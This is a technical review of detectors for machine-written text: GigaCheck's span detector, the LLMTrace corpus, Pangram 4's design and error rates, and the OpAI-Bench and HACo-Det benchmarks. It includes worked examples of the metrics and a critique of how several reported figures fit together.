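- The L1 loss is the error in the centre plus the error in the width. For words 420 to 610 it is 0.0145 + 0.009 = 0.0235.
- The generalised IoU loss is 1 minus the IoU when the spans overlap, here 0.14. When they don't overlap, plain IoU is 0 at any distance and gives training no sense of direction. Generalised IoU goes negative instead: it is minus the gap between the spans, divided by the full stretch from the start of one to the end of the other. A prediction of words 701 to 800 scores −100/400 = −0.25, and words 901 to 1,000 score −300/600 = −0.5.
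- The focal loss trains the confidence. In its usual form, it is −(1 − p)² log p for a true span. At p = 0.9 the extra factor makes the loss 100 times smaller than ordinary cross-entropy, while at p = 0.1 it hardly changes it. Easy cases therefore count for little. This is useful with 18 queries and at most two true spans, because at least 16 predictions on every essay are background.

GigaCheck weights these losses 10, 1 and 4, so the position errors in the example add 0.24 through L1 and 0.14 through generalised IoU. The two complement each other because a boundary that is off by 20 words adds the same L1 loss to a 50-word span as to a 500-word span, but lowers the IoU of the short span much more.

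Early in training the pairing is unstable, and a query may match one true span in one round and a different one in the next. *DN-DETR* (2022) measured this instability and reduced it with denoising, which shifts the true spans at random and feeds them to the decoder as extra queries to be restored. These queries need no matching, because the true span behind each one is already known. A mask keeps the ordinary queries from seeing the shifted spans, and the extra queries are used only in training. In image detection, denoising raised average precision by 1.9 points over DAB-DETR. *GigaCheck* tested DAB-DETR and two other relatives of DETR without denoising, and the version with it consistently did best.

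### Mean average precision

IoU scores a single span, so researchers use average precision to score a detector on a whole test set. They rank all its predicted spans by confidence and count a prediction as correct if its IoU with a true span exceeds some threshold. Going down the ranking, they record the precision so far each time a prediction matches a new true span. They then average these values over all the true spans, counting undetected spans as 0.

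Suppose a test set has four true spans and the detector makes four predictions. From most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong and right. The precision is 1 at the first two finds and 3/4 at the third, and the span the detector misses counts as 0. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. The share of spans found would be 0.75 regardless of how many false spans the detector reported, but average precision also falls when confident predictions are wrong.

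Mean average precision (mAP@0.5:0.95) repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results. The prediction of words 420 to 610 has an IoU of 0.86, so it counts as correct at the eight thresholds up to 0.85 and wrong at 0.90 and 0.95. If the test set contained only the true span from this example and the detector made only this prediction, the mAP would be 0.8.

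### Localisation results

RoFT's measures are in sentences, so GigaCheck converts each predicted start into a sentence number. A start in the first half of a sentence maps to that sentence, and a start in the second half maps to the next one.

| Detector | RoFT accuracy | RoFT soft accuracy | RoFT MSE | RoFT-chatgpt accuracy | RoFT-chatgpt MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa + SEP | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.6 | 0.55 | 3.1 |
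| GigaCheck, untuned Mistral | 0.60 | 0.81 | 2.8 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| GigaCheck, tuned Mistral | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 1.0 |

On the original RoFT dataset, GigaCheck has much of its lead even without tuning the backbone. On RoFT-chatgpt, the untuned version is less accurate than the best RoBERTa model, and tuning adds 16 points. GigaCheck uses both a newer, much larger language model and a new kind of head, so the comparison with RoBERTa doesn't show how much the interval head contributes.

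On the TriBERT essays, GigaCheck had an F1@3 of 0.646, compared with 0.575 for TriBERT. Nearly all of the gain comes from essays with three boundaries, where GigaCheck scored 0.801 and TriBERT 0.622. TriBERT scored slightly higher on essays with one boundary, 0.455 to 0.444, and the models tied on essays with two. Unlike TriBERT, GigaCheck has no fixed averaging width that suits some numbers of boundaries better than others.

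Accuracy fell when the researchers left one RoFT-chatgpt genre out of training and tested on it.

| Genre left out | GigaCheck accuracy | Phi-1.5 perplexity accuracy | GigaCheck mAP@0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| News | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Speeches | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Recipes | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| None | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |

GigaCheck did better than the perplexity method on three of the four unfamiliar genres, but it got only a third of the recipes exactly right. Its mAP is almost the same on recipes and speeches, but its accuracy differs by 17 points. Accuracy gives no credit for a near miss, but mAP can. If a model wrote the last five of ten equally long sentences and the detector starts its span one sentence late, the accuracy for that text is 0, but the IoU is 0.8, so the span counts as a match at the six thresholds up to 0.75. Recipe steps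 are often short, so missing one sentence probably means missing little text.

### Classification on MAGE

The classifier's main test was MAGE, a collection of 447,674 texts from 27 language models and from sources including Reddit, news, reviews and scientific writing. The metric is average recall, the mean of the shares of human and machine texts that a detector identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The table splits average recall into a false positive rate and machine recall, and compares GigaCheck with Longformer, the strongest detector tested in the MAGE paper.

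| Test | GigaCheck FPR | GigaCheck recall | GigaCheck average recall | Longformer FPR | Longformer recall | Longformer average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 4.3% | 96.5% | 0.96 | 17.2% | 98.3% | 0.91 |
| Unseen models | 4.4% | 89.0% | 0.92 | 16.7% | 89.9% | 0.87 |
| Unseen domains and model | 20.3% | 97.4% | 0.89 | 47.5% | 99.1% | 0.76 |
| Paraphrased text | 20.3% | 58.2% | 0.69 | 47.8% | 81.7% | 0.67 |

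New domains and new generators cause different errors. When the test texts came from unseen models, GigaCheck missed more machine text but its false positive rate stayed the same. When the domains were also new, it caught nearly all the machine text but wrongly flagged a fifth of the human texts. Its average recall was still 0.89, but a school could not use a detector that wrongly flags so many human texts.

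GigaCheck describes its model as resistant to paraphrasing, but the figures don't support this. Paraphrasing cut the model's recall from 97.4% to 58.2%, and its AUROC was 0.74, just below Longformer's 0.75. GigaCheck's average recall was higher than Longformer's only because Longformer flagged almost half of the human texts as machine-generated. GigaCheck's false positive rate was lower partly because mistakes on human text counted double in its training.

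The researchers also tried larger backbones on the familiar MAGE data.

| Backbone | FPR | Recall | Average recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 4.3% | 96.5% | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Mistral, 12 billion | 4.7% | 97.3% | 0.963 | 0.994 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 3.1% | 96.8% | 0.969 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 16.6% | 96.6% | 0.900 | 0.970 |

The paper gives an average recall of 0.834 for the 72-billion-parameter model, but that is only the share of human texts the model recognised (83.38%). Averaging it with the 96.62% recall on machine-generated texts gives 0.900. The drop is therefore about 6 points, not the 13 implied by the reported figure, and it comes entirely from false positives.

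The researchers suggest overfitting, which is a reasonable guess, but the largest backbone differed in more than size. It comes from a different company and had already been trained to follow instructions, while the 12- and 24-billion-parameter versions were base models. Within the Mistral family, more than tripling the size raised average recall by less than one point, so the researchers used the 7-billion-parameter version for everything else.

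### Why these scores don't rank the two heads

The classifier's 0.96 and the span detector's 0.65 are scores on different metrics, so they don't show that classification works better. Guessing scores 0.5 on average recall, about 0.1 on RoFT accuracy and 0.17 on F1@3. The texts differ too. Each MAGE text has one author, while the RoFT and TriBERT texts in the localisation tests come from collections built around mixed writing. The model weights also differ, since each dataset had its own tuned or untuned backbone.

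A fair comparison would test both heads on the same documents and the same task, either by applying a labelling threshold to the span detector's output or by running the classifier over windows of text. *GigaCheck* does neither. It also does not report how often the span detector marks passages in documents written entirely by humans, which anyone replacing a classifier with the span detector would want to know.

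### LLMTrace, one corpus for both tasks

*LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025), a later project by the same group, narrows some of these gaps with a corpus in English and Russian for both tasks. The classification part has about 589,000 texts from people and 38 language models. The localisation part has 79,342 texts labelled character by character, about 27,700 of them mixed.

The researchers made mixed texts in three ways. They had a strong model fill gaps left by removing random sentences from human texts, had models continue human texts, and paid editors to rework machine-written texts. The editors could add phrases of as few as five words inside a paragraph or rewrite every second sentence. A program then compared the edited text with the original, character by character, and marked the unchanged text as machine-written, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement.

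Tolstykh and colleagues trained both kinds of detector with two backbones, Mistral-7B and the 307-million-parameter multilingual model mmBERT. The table gives results for the versions trained on both languages.

| Backbone | Classifier: recall at 1% FPR | Span detector: mAP@0.5 | Span detector: mAP@0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.9% | 0.898 | 0.792 |
| mmBERT | 93.0% | 0.887 | 0.786 |

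With the small backbone, the classifier misses 7.0% of machine text, against 2.1% with the larger one at the same FPR. The span detector loses only about one point of mAP, possibly because it trains its own encoder and decoder on top of frozen features and so depends less on the backbone.

Even GigaCheck's classifier and span detector aren't directly comparable, because they were trained on different data. The classifier trained on about 411,000 texts, each entirely human or entirely machine-written, while the span detector trained on a separate set of about 54,000 texts that included mixed ones. Tolstykh and colleagues also didn't train a sequence-labelling detector on the corpus, so the results can't show whether predicting intervals works better than labelling tokens.

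The mAP of 0.898 flatters the span detector a little. On each kind of mixed text it scored lower.

| Texts (Mistral-7B backbone) | mAP@0.5 | mAP@0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 0.898 | 0.792 |
| Model continued a human text | 0.855 | 0.692 |
| Model filled gaps in a human text | 0.838 | 0.660 |
| Person edited a machine text | 0.733 | 0.532 |

The whole test set also contains texts written entirely by a model. The correct span for such a text covers all of it, which is much easier to predict and probably raises the overall score. Text that people had edited was the hardest for both backbones.

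Text length affected the span detector much more than the classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, the bilingual Mistral classifier's recall was 94.8% on texts under 100 words, 99.4% on those between 100 and 400, and 97.5% on longer ones. The span detector's recall fell from 0.84 on mixed texts of up to 200 words to 0.15 on those of 2,000 words or more, while its precision stayed around 0.95. In long documents, it therefore misses most machine-generated passages but rarely marks a wrong one.

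The 0.84 is also generous, because a true span counts as found if it overlaps exactly one predicted span that touches no other true span, even if the two share only a few characters. The calculation leaves out spans that the detector split or merged. When a match required an IoU of at least 0.8, the Mistral version matched 56% of the spans in gap-filled texts and 48% in texts that people had edited.

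The input limit is a plausible cause of the collapse on long texts. Both detectors were trained on at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. A classifier can judge a long text by one author from its opening, because the rest has the same label. A span detector that saw only the opening would miss every later machine-written passage without producing false positives, which is the pattern in the results. *GigaCheck* describes splitting longer documents into chunks, but a split can cut a span in two or hide the context around it. Long texts also tend to contain more spans, and the span detector's F1 fell from at least 0.85 on texts with one to five spans to about 0.75 on texts with six or more.

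Closed commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini produced 4,539 of the 4,716 texts in the span detector's mixed test set, and the Mistral version had an F1 of 0.83 on them. Its F1 was 0.48 on text from small open models with up to 8 billion parameters, but there were only 32 such texts. The researchers also retrained the mmBERT version of the classifier without any models from one developer at a time (Mistral, DeepSeek or Meta's Llama). Its recall on the excluded developer's text, at a 1% false positive rate, changed by at most 1.3 points.

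The detectors did much worse on texts from a different collection. Without training on MAGE, the Mistral classifier had an average recall of 0.68 and an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for the GigaCheck classifier that had trained on it. The span detector had a soft accuracy of 0.39 on RoFT, about the same as the human players' 0.40, and 0.58 on RoFT-chatgpt. GigaCheck used the same untuned Mistral features but trained its span head on these datasets, and it reached 0.81 and 0.80. Tolstykh and colleagues attribute the larger gap on RoFT to its old generators, GPT-2 and CTRL, which their corpus barely covers. The drop on MAGE suggests that the source and style of the texts matter too. *GigaCheck*'s own span detector later struggled with documents that a model had revised sentence by sentence, according to *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*.

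## Pangram 4, a commercial detector that combines both approaches

Pangram 4, which Pangram Labs released on 29 July 2026, has one head that rates a whole window of text, as a classifier does, and another that labels every token in it. The heads share one backbone, and a later step merges their outputs into one set of labels. GigaCheck's classifier and span detector also come from a single language model, but the researchers trained and ran them separately.

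Pangram describes the system in a model card and in the *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026). Two writers at eesel, which uses Pangram to check drafts from its own AI writing tool, have reviewed the model card in detail. Utomo (2026), in *Pangram 4*, explains the design, and Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, examines the error rates, most of which come from Pangram's own tests.

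### The backbone and its training

The backbone is an open-weight language model that Pangram does not name. It is a sparse mixture of experts: its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters without a proportional increase in computation. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, Pangram 4 is six times larger than its predecessor.

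The company trained it with LoRA in two stages. After the first stage, it merged the small added matrices into the original weights, then trained a fresh set on top of the merged model. Training took four days on eight graphics processors, compared with about nine hours on the same number for the 2025 contest model. The training data still pairs human texts with synthetic mirrors. It also includes human texts that a language model has partly edited, as the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains in *Interpreting Pangram*.

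### From a window of text to a label

Four heads share the backbone's features.

| Head | Output | Affects the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | One of 15 levels of AI involvement for the window | Yes |
| Token source | Human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, for every token | Yes |
| Mixed authorship | Whether the window contains text from more than one kind of source | Yes |
| Humaniser | Human, AI-generated, AI-edited or humanised AI text | No |

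The system processes a document as follows:

1. It cuts the document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens.
2. It gives the backbone, which reads from left to right, each window twice in a row. In the second copy, every token comes after a complete copy of the window.
3. The heads make their predictions for each window.
4. Where windows overlap, the system averages the predictions for each token.
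5. A conditional random field (CRF) with three possible labels combines the predictions of the segment, token and mixed-authorship heads over the whole document, and the Viterbi algorithm picks the best sequence.
6. A vote within each sentence gives all its tokens the same label, and the system removes runs shorter than about two sentences.

In the 1,000-word example document, a model wrote words 401 to 600. If the windows cover words 1–512, 257–768 and 489–1,000, machine text makes up 22%, 39% and 22% of them. Word 500 lies in all three windows, so the token head gives it three probabilities of being AI-generated. If these are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, their average is 0.8.

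The mixed-authorship head addresses the weakness of EditLens's single score. A moderate level of AI involvement in the second window could mean light polishing throughout or a few machine-written sentences. If the head also indicates more than one source, it is more likely that some tokens are AI-generated and the rest are human-written.

The CRF needs calibrated inputs, meaning probabilities that match how often the predictions are right. If the token head gave each of 30 tokens in a sentence a 60% chance of being AI-generated, and the CRF treated these predictions as independent, the odds that the sentence is AI-generated would be 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000 to 1. But the 30 predictions come from nearly the same context, so they are closer to one weak clue repeated 30 times. Calibration has to reduce the weight of these predictions, or the token head would outweigh the other two.

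Rounding to sentences makes the boundaries somewhat less accurate. If the machine passage started at word 409, sentence 21 would have 12 machine words and 8 human ones, and the vote would mark all 20 as AI-generated. The minimum run has a larger effect, because it usually removes a single machine-written sentence between human ones. Two 20-word sentences are 40 words, so the resolution is roughly twice as fine as the 75 words of version 3.1. That is still too coarse for much of the CoAuthor collection, where stretches by one author average three sentences or fewer in nearly half the texts.

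### Reading the result

For each segment, Pangram 4 returns a label, a score, a confidence level and a separate humaniser score. The main score is

AI assistance score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted).

A score of 0.62 could come from probabilities of 0.62 for AI-generated and 0.38 for human, or from 0.30 for AI-generated, 0.64 for AI-assisted and 0.06 for human. The most likely label is AI-generated in the first case and AI-assisted in the second. The label and the score can also disagree because the label comes from the CRF's decoding, not from a threshold on the score.

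The confidence level (high, medium or low) measures how strongly the CRF's probabilities favour one label. Utomo reports that, according to the model card, the level isn't a calibrated probability. The CRF can strongly favour the wrong label, particularly if it counts related clues more than once.

The humaniser head provides information that was lost in the final score of version 3.3.2. Training this head doesn't change the backbone, and the head doesn't affect the label. A segment is flagged as "humanised" when its score reaches 0.91, so a passage could have both a human label and a humaniser flag.

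Pangram 4 classifies a document as "Human" if it labels at least 90% of the characters human, "AI" if it labels at least 80% AI-generated, and "Mixed" otherwise. The table applies these rules to four documents, assuming that Pangram 4 labels every segment correctly.

| Document | Human | AI-assisted | AI-generated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 machine words in 1,000 | 92% | 0% | 8% | Human |
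| The example document | 80% | 0% | 20% | Mixed |
| The example, with the person's 800 words polished by a model | 0% | 80% | 20% | Mixed |
| 850 machine words in 1,000 | 15% | 0% | 85% | AI |

*IdeaLens* used a different rule for Pangram 4, under which the third document scored 0.6 and counted as AI. Two studies can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same text even when Pangram 4 gives it the same segment labels.

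### The company's error rates

The headline figures come from large collections of texts, each written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine. A "Mixed" verdict on such a text counts as an error.

| Texts | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, English web pages | 1,000,000 | 41 | 0.0041% |
| Human, web pages in 104 languages | 996,273 | 14 | 0.0014% |
| Machine, English, 26 models | 519,993 | 1,766 | 0.3396% |
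| Machine, 18 languages | 190,149 | about 2,360 | 1.24% |

The last row of Utomo's table lists 23,578 errors, which would be a rate of 12.4%. No single language has a rate above 5.3%, so the count probably has an extra digit. The table above uses the count that matches 1.24%.

The previous version, 3.3.2, missed 1.99% of the same English machine texts, nearly six times as many as Pangram 4. The Decoder also reports a fourteenfold drop in false positives. Pangram gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050% for Pangram 4's English false positive rate. A standard calculation for 41 false positives gives a slightly wider interval, about 0.0029% to 0.0056%.

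Of the 26 generators, Grok 4.3 was the hardest to detect, with 0.605% of its texts missed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest, at 0.130%. The miss rate for Google's Gemini family fell from 5.14% to 0.50%. Pangram found no meaningful link between a model's release date and how often the detector missed its text. This may not hold for models released after the test, since version 3.2 had missed text from new models.

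Pangram 4's false positive rate of about 1 in 24,000 applies to ordinary web pages, and the rate can be much higher on other kinds of writing. In the model card for version 3.3, Masrour and colleagues list rates from 0.00% on speeches to 0.49% on poetry. Pangram (2026) still advertised a rate of 1 in 10,000 in the launch press release, more than twice the new figure.

Even a very low FPR adds up when a school checks everything. Kharisma quotes an academic who estimated that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over a four-year degree. At an FPR of 0.01%, 5% to 10% of honest students would get at least one false flag, and at 0.0041%, 2% to 4% would. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A writer whose style resembles machine text may be flagged repeatedly while most students never are, so an average over a million unrelated pages can't show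 the risk to any one person.

Kharisma calculates that an outside test would need about 73,000 human texts with no errors to confirm a rate this low. No independent study of any version had used close to that many when the review appeared in August 2026. A later test of version 4.1, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), found an FPR of 0.00% and a recall of 96.7% on fully machine-written documents. The resulting miss rate of 3.3% is about ten times the company's figure for version 4.

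### Why the AUROC does not fit the error rates

Glickenhaus and colleagues report that Pangram 4 wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts, misses 0.3396% of machine texts and has an AUROC of 0.9916. These three figures can't all come from the same score on the same set of texts.

Suppose they did, with a single cut on the score. Of the machine texts, 99.6604% would score above the cut, and 99.9959% of the human texts would score below it. Pick one machine text and one human text at random. The chance that the machine text is above the cut and the human text is below it is

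0.996604 × 0.999959 ≈ 0.9966.

In every such pair the machine text has the higher score, so the AUROC must be at least 0.9966, even if all the remaining pairs are in the wrong order. The reported AUROC, 0.9916, is below this minimum.

The "Mixed" verdict doesn't explain the gap. If "Mixed" counts as an error for both kinds of text, the correct machine texts all have the verdict "AI" and the correct human texts all have the verdict "Human", so nearly all pairs are still in the right order. Rounding the score to a yes-or-no answer doesn't explain it either. With ties counted as half, a yes-or-no verdict has an AUROC of

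(1 + recall − FPR) / 2 = (1 + 0.996604 − 0.000041) / 2 ≈ 0.9983.

The AUROC must therefore come from different texts, a different score, or both. Kharisma lists a separate test set for each figure. The FPR comes from a million web pages in FineWeb, a public collection of web text, the false negative rate from the 519,993 machine texts, and the AUROC from "Pangram's own corpus", so different texts are the likelier explanation. If the score was the same, any threshold that kept the FPR at 0.0041% would miss at least 0.84% of the machine texts in that corpus, about two and a half times the reported false negative rate. That would mean the corpus is harder to classify, perhaps because it includes short or edited texts.

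The AUROC could also be based on a different score, since Kharisma's table doesn't name the one used. A researcher who needs a continuous score would naturally use the AI assistance score, but the verdicts come from the CRF's labels and the character shares. A text can get the verdict "AI" with only a moderate assistance score, which would lower the AUROC without adding any wrong verdicts. The three figures could all be correct, but the AUROC comes from a different test than the two error rates.

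### Edited, mixed and humanised text

On essays that a language model had heavily edited, Pangram 4 returned "Mixed" 55% of the time, up from 5.5% before. It still labelled the other 45% "Human" or "AI". Ronacher notes that people who use a language model as a writing assistant often find their posts labelled 100% AI, though they don't feel that a machine wrote them.

Pangram 4 now labels only 0.01% of student writing lightly edited with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini as fully AI, down from 0.18%. That figure doesn't count any essays labelled "Mixed", a label that a teacher might still treat as evidence of cheating.

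Glickenhaus and colleagues also claim better detection of boundaries and of AI assistance interleaved with human writing, but their abstract gives no figures for either. The token head should help with both, though the two-sentence minimum limits the gain on closely interleaved text, and it is easy to improve on version 3's boundary detection.

The company reports that Pangram 4 caught 98.83% of humanised text across 13 commercial tools. *IdeaLens* compared recall on clean machine texts with recall on humanised or deliberately altered versions. Recall fell by an average of 4.9 percentage points for Pangram 4 and 42.6 for the open 3-billion-parameter EditLens model. On one set of humanised texts, Pangram 4's recall fell from 100% to 94.9%.

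Pangram 4's results on public benchmarks are less consistent. On one part of DetectRL, which includes several kinds of text, it had an F1 of 96.93, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa baseline had 99.75. It also scored below Pangram 3 on every part of DetectRL. One possible cause is that a detector built to recognise mixed writing returns "Mixed" more often, which the company's scoring counts as an error on texts with one author. The company ran these tests itself, on datasets that others had built.

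### Stated limits

The model card sets a minimum length of 50 words and says the input should be prose in complete sentences. It repeats the version 3.3 card's warnings about manuals, templated writing and equations, and adds short conversational replies, source code, tables of contents and reference lists. Users should remove headers and footers, and submit raw text or a Word file instead of a PDF, because extracting text from a PDF can introduce stray characters.

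*SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on machine-written mathematical proofs, using text extracted from PDFs. The detector caught only 32.4% of them, even with "Mixed" counted as a detection.

Pangram lists 24 supported languages, but the share of machine text it misses varies widely between them. It misses 0.28% in Czech, 0.34% in English, 0.89% in Spanish, 1.78% in French, 3.17% in Persian and 5.32% in Urdu. Most languages had no false positives in the company's test, and the highest rate was 0.036%, for Ukrainian. Someone who checks an Urdu article can therefore put more trust in an "AI" verdict than in a "Human" one.

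The card also warns that a passage may get one label on its own and another inside a longer document. This is hard to avoid with Pangram's design, because surrounding text changes the backbone's features, the segment head's rating of the window and which labels the CRF scores highest for neighbouring tokens. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes trials with Pangram in which identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. The paper also includes a Pangram 4.1 report on a 3,755-word article that openly quotes ChatGPT at length. Pangram classified 93% of the article as human, including some of the passages that the article attributes to ChatGPT, and some of those with high confidence.

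## Benchmarks that run both kinds of detector on the same documents

Most detectors either rate whole windows or label single tokens, though Pangram 4 does both. A benchmark that tests both kinds on the same documents has to either convert one kind of output into the other or score each detector in its own unit.

### Converting one output into the other

Researchers locate machine text with a classifier by cutting the document into windows and scoring each one. In the 1,000-word example document, a model wrote words 401 to 600. Four windows of 250 words contain 0%, 40%, 40% and 0% machine text. If the classifier flags only windows that are at least half machine-written, it misses the whole passage.

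A threshold of 30% would flag the two middle windows, which catches all 200 machine words but wrongly marks 300 human ones. Overlapping windows work better. If a new window starts every 125 words, one covers words 376 to 625 and is 80% machine-written, and flagging only that window wrongly marks 50 human words. However, this requires seven windows instead of four, and each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm on a human document. The example also assumes that the classifier's score tracks the share of machine text in a window, which is doubtful for a classifier trained on texts with one author each.

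Going the other way, a span-level detector gives a document verdict when one adds up its token labels. If it has recall r and false positive rate f on tokens, and a document's true machine share is s, it marks on average

r·s + f·(1 − s)

of the document. With r = 90% and f = 5%, it marks 22% of the example document, close to the true 20%. Missed words and false alarms partly cancel, so a good estimate of the share can hide badly placed spans. On an entirely human document the same detector marks 5%. A labelling threshold of 10% would forgive that, but if any machine text at all counts, nearly every human document becomes a false positive.

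### Nine versions of every document

*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (June 2026) scores each detector on the unit of text it classifies. Its benchmark, OpAI-Bench, starts from 15,722 human-written essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts, and turns each into AI-edited text in eight steps.

| Version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
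|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | None | Polish | Paraphrase | Change style | Compress | Expand | Change style | Paraphrase | Polish |
| Sentences rewritten | 0% | 15% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |

A program shuffles the document's sentences once and selects them for rewriting in that order. For each version, a language model starts from the previous one and rewrites the newly selected sentences along with those selected earlier, so a sentence selected for version 1 has been rewritten eight times by version 8. The model rewrites one sentence at a time and must keep each sentence's names, numbers and facts. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the 279,794 versions in the main dataset.

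Every word of a rewritten sentence counts as machine text, even if the rewrite was only a light polish, and every document from version 1 onwards counts as AI-involved. The shuffling scatters the rewritten sentences. In a 20-sentence document at version 4, authorship switches about ten times on average, whereas the MOSAIC benchmark used to test SenFlow groups machine sentences into one to three blocks.

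The researchers ran eight document-level detectors, seven sentence-level ones (three of them general language models prompted to label each sentence) and two that label tokens or spans. Every document, sentence and word is labelled human at version 0 and machine at version 8. The share that a detector flags is therefore its FPR at version 0 and its recall at version 8, whichever unit it labels. The table gives these shares for eight of the detectors, none of which was trained on the benchmark.

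| Detector | Unit | Human essays flagged | Rewritten essays flagged | Human news flagged | Rewritten news flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Document | 28.8% | 55.8% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Document | 16.3% | 12.1% | 47.7% | 23.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sentence | 8.8% | 64.3% | 8.1% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Sentence | 0.9% | 43.1% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| GenAI-Sentence | Sentence | 48.3% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
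| SeqXGPT | Sentence | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DAMASHA's detector | Token | 10.9% | 41.3% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| GigaCheck | Span | 1.3% | 51.1% | 0.5% | 15.2% |

Document-level detectors hardly responded to the amount of editing. RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model, responded only on essays, where it also flagged more than a quarter of the untouched originals. The researchers credit Fast-DetectGPT with detecting early edits in reports and news because its F1 scores at version 1 were 61.3 and 65.0. But it flagged 44.2% of the lightly polished reports and 41.7% of the untouched ones. For news, the rates were 48.5% and 47.7%. Its F1 is still fairly high because every document at version 1 counts as AI-involved, so there are no human documents to flag wrongly. By version 8 it flagged only 18.9% of the reports, so it classified rewritten reports as human more often than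 the originals.

F1 is also misleading at the sentence level. On reports, GenAI-Sentence, a token labeller whose labels the researchers aggregate by sentence, had an F1 of 29.0 at version 1, 62.9 at version 4 and 88.9 at version 8. Nearly all of this apparent improvement comes from the rising share of machine sentences. The detector flagged 79% of the sentences in untouched reports. A program that flags 80% of sentences at random has an F1 of 2 × 0.8c / (0.8 + c), where c is the share of rewritten sentences, which gives about 25, 62 and 89 at the same three versions.

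The general language models' miss rates did change with editing, but the type of edit mattered as much as the amount. In essays, Gemini 3 Flash missed 38% of the rewritten sentences at version 3, 59% after compression at version 4, 28% after a change of style at version 6, and 57% at version 8, when a model had polished every sentence. A final polish apparently removes some of what made the earlier rewrites detectable.

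GigaCheck's results supply a figure missing from its own paper, the share of wholly human text that its span detector marks. This was between 0.5% and 2.5%, depending on the genre. The caution had a cost. On essays, GigaCheck found 4% of the rewritten text at version 1, 29% at version 3, 17% at version 4 and 51% at version 8. Even on fully rewritten government reports it found only 11%. DAMASHA's detector made more false alarms on all four genres and found less of the fully rewritten essays and news. (The paper gives two sets of figures for this detector, which differ by up to 8 points. The table uses the set that comes with miss rates.)

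To explain the dip at version 4, the researchers varied one factor at a time. When they held the type of edit fixed and varied the share of rewritten sentences, detection did not collapse in every case at 50%. When they held the share fixed, compressed text was generally harder to detect than paraphrased text, and expanded text was the easiest. Compression leaves fewer words to judge and removes padding that may help detectors identify a model's writing. The dip shrank but did not disappear when the models edited every version directly from the human original, so repeated editing explains only part of it.

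The researchers also conclude that half-edited versions are often harder to detect than either extreme. That holds for some detectors, but not for Gemini 3 Flash on essays, where its accuracy was 67.3% at version 4 and 43.1% at version 8. Sentence detectors trained on the benchmark were generally more consistent, though their results depended on the genre and the model that did the editing.

The low recall figures do not apply to text that a model wrote from scratch, because version 8 is a human text that a model reworded sentence by sentence under strict instructions. They also do not cover commercial detectors, which the test did not include.

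### HACo-Det and the share of machine-written words

OpAI-Bench counts every word of a polished sentence as machine text. *HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower rule. A model paraphrased several runs of 10 to 15 sentences in each of 11,200 human texts, which average about 3,900 words. A word in the paraphrase counts as machine-written only if it did not appear, in the same tense, in the original run. If a model turns "The committee postponed the vote until Friday" into "The panel postponed the vote to Friday", only "panel" and "to" count as machine-written, provided neither occurs elsewhere in the original run. In the sentence-level labels, the whole sentence counts as machine-written.

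Under the two rules, very different shares of the same documents count as machine text. A random guesser's precision, which equals the share of positive items, was 30% for sentences and 12% for words in this test. So only about 40% of the words in a paraphrased sentence have the machine label. Su and colleagues convert word labels into sentence labels by majority vote, which would label many paraphrased sentences human even if every word label were correct.

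They adapted seven existing detection methods to label words. The table gives macro-F1 for four of them.

| Detector | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the dataset | 0.831 | 0.966 |
| SeqXGPT, trained on the dataset | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| DetectGPT | 0.375 | 0.459 |
| Random guessing | 0.433 | 0.497 |

The zero-shot methods had a word-level AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. DeBERTa caught 95% of the paraphrased sentences. A vote over accurate word labels would be unlikely to catch that many, so DeBERTa may have learned to mark whole runs of words. Its word-level F1 stayed between 0.776 and 0.830 on genres absent from its training data, but it transferred poorly to SeqXGPT's benchmark, which mixes human and machine text differently. Both trained detectors did better on longer inputs at both levels, which is a reason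 not to cut documents into short windows.

Su and colleagues also add up the labels to estimate each document's AI ratio, the share that is machine-written. DeBERTa's word-based estimates were off by 1.84 percentage points on average. It missed 31% of the machine-written words, and 29% of the words it marked as machine-written were human, but the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled, as in the formula above. A reader could therefore trust DeBERTa's percentage more than its highlighting.

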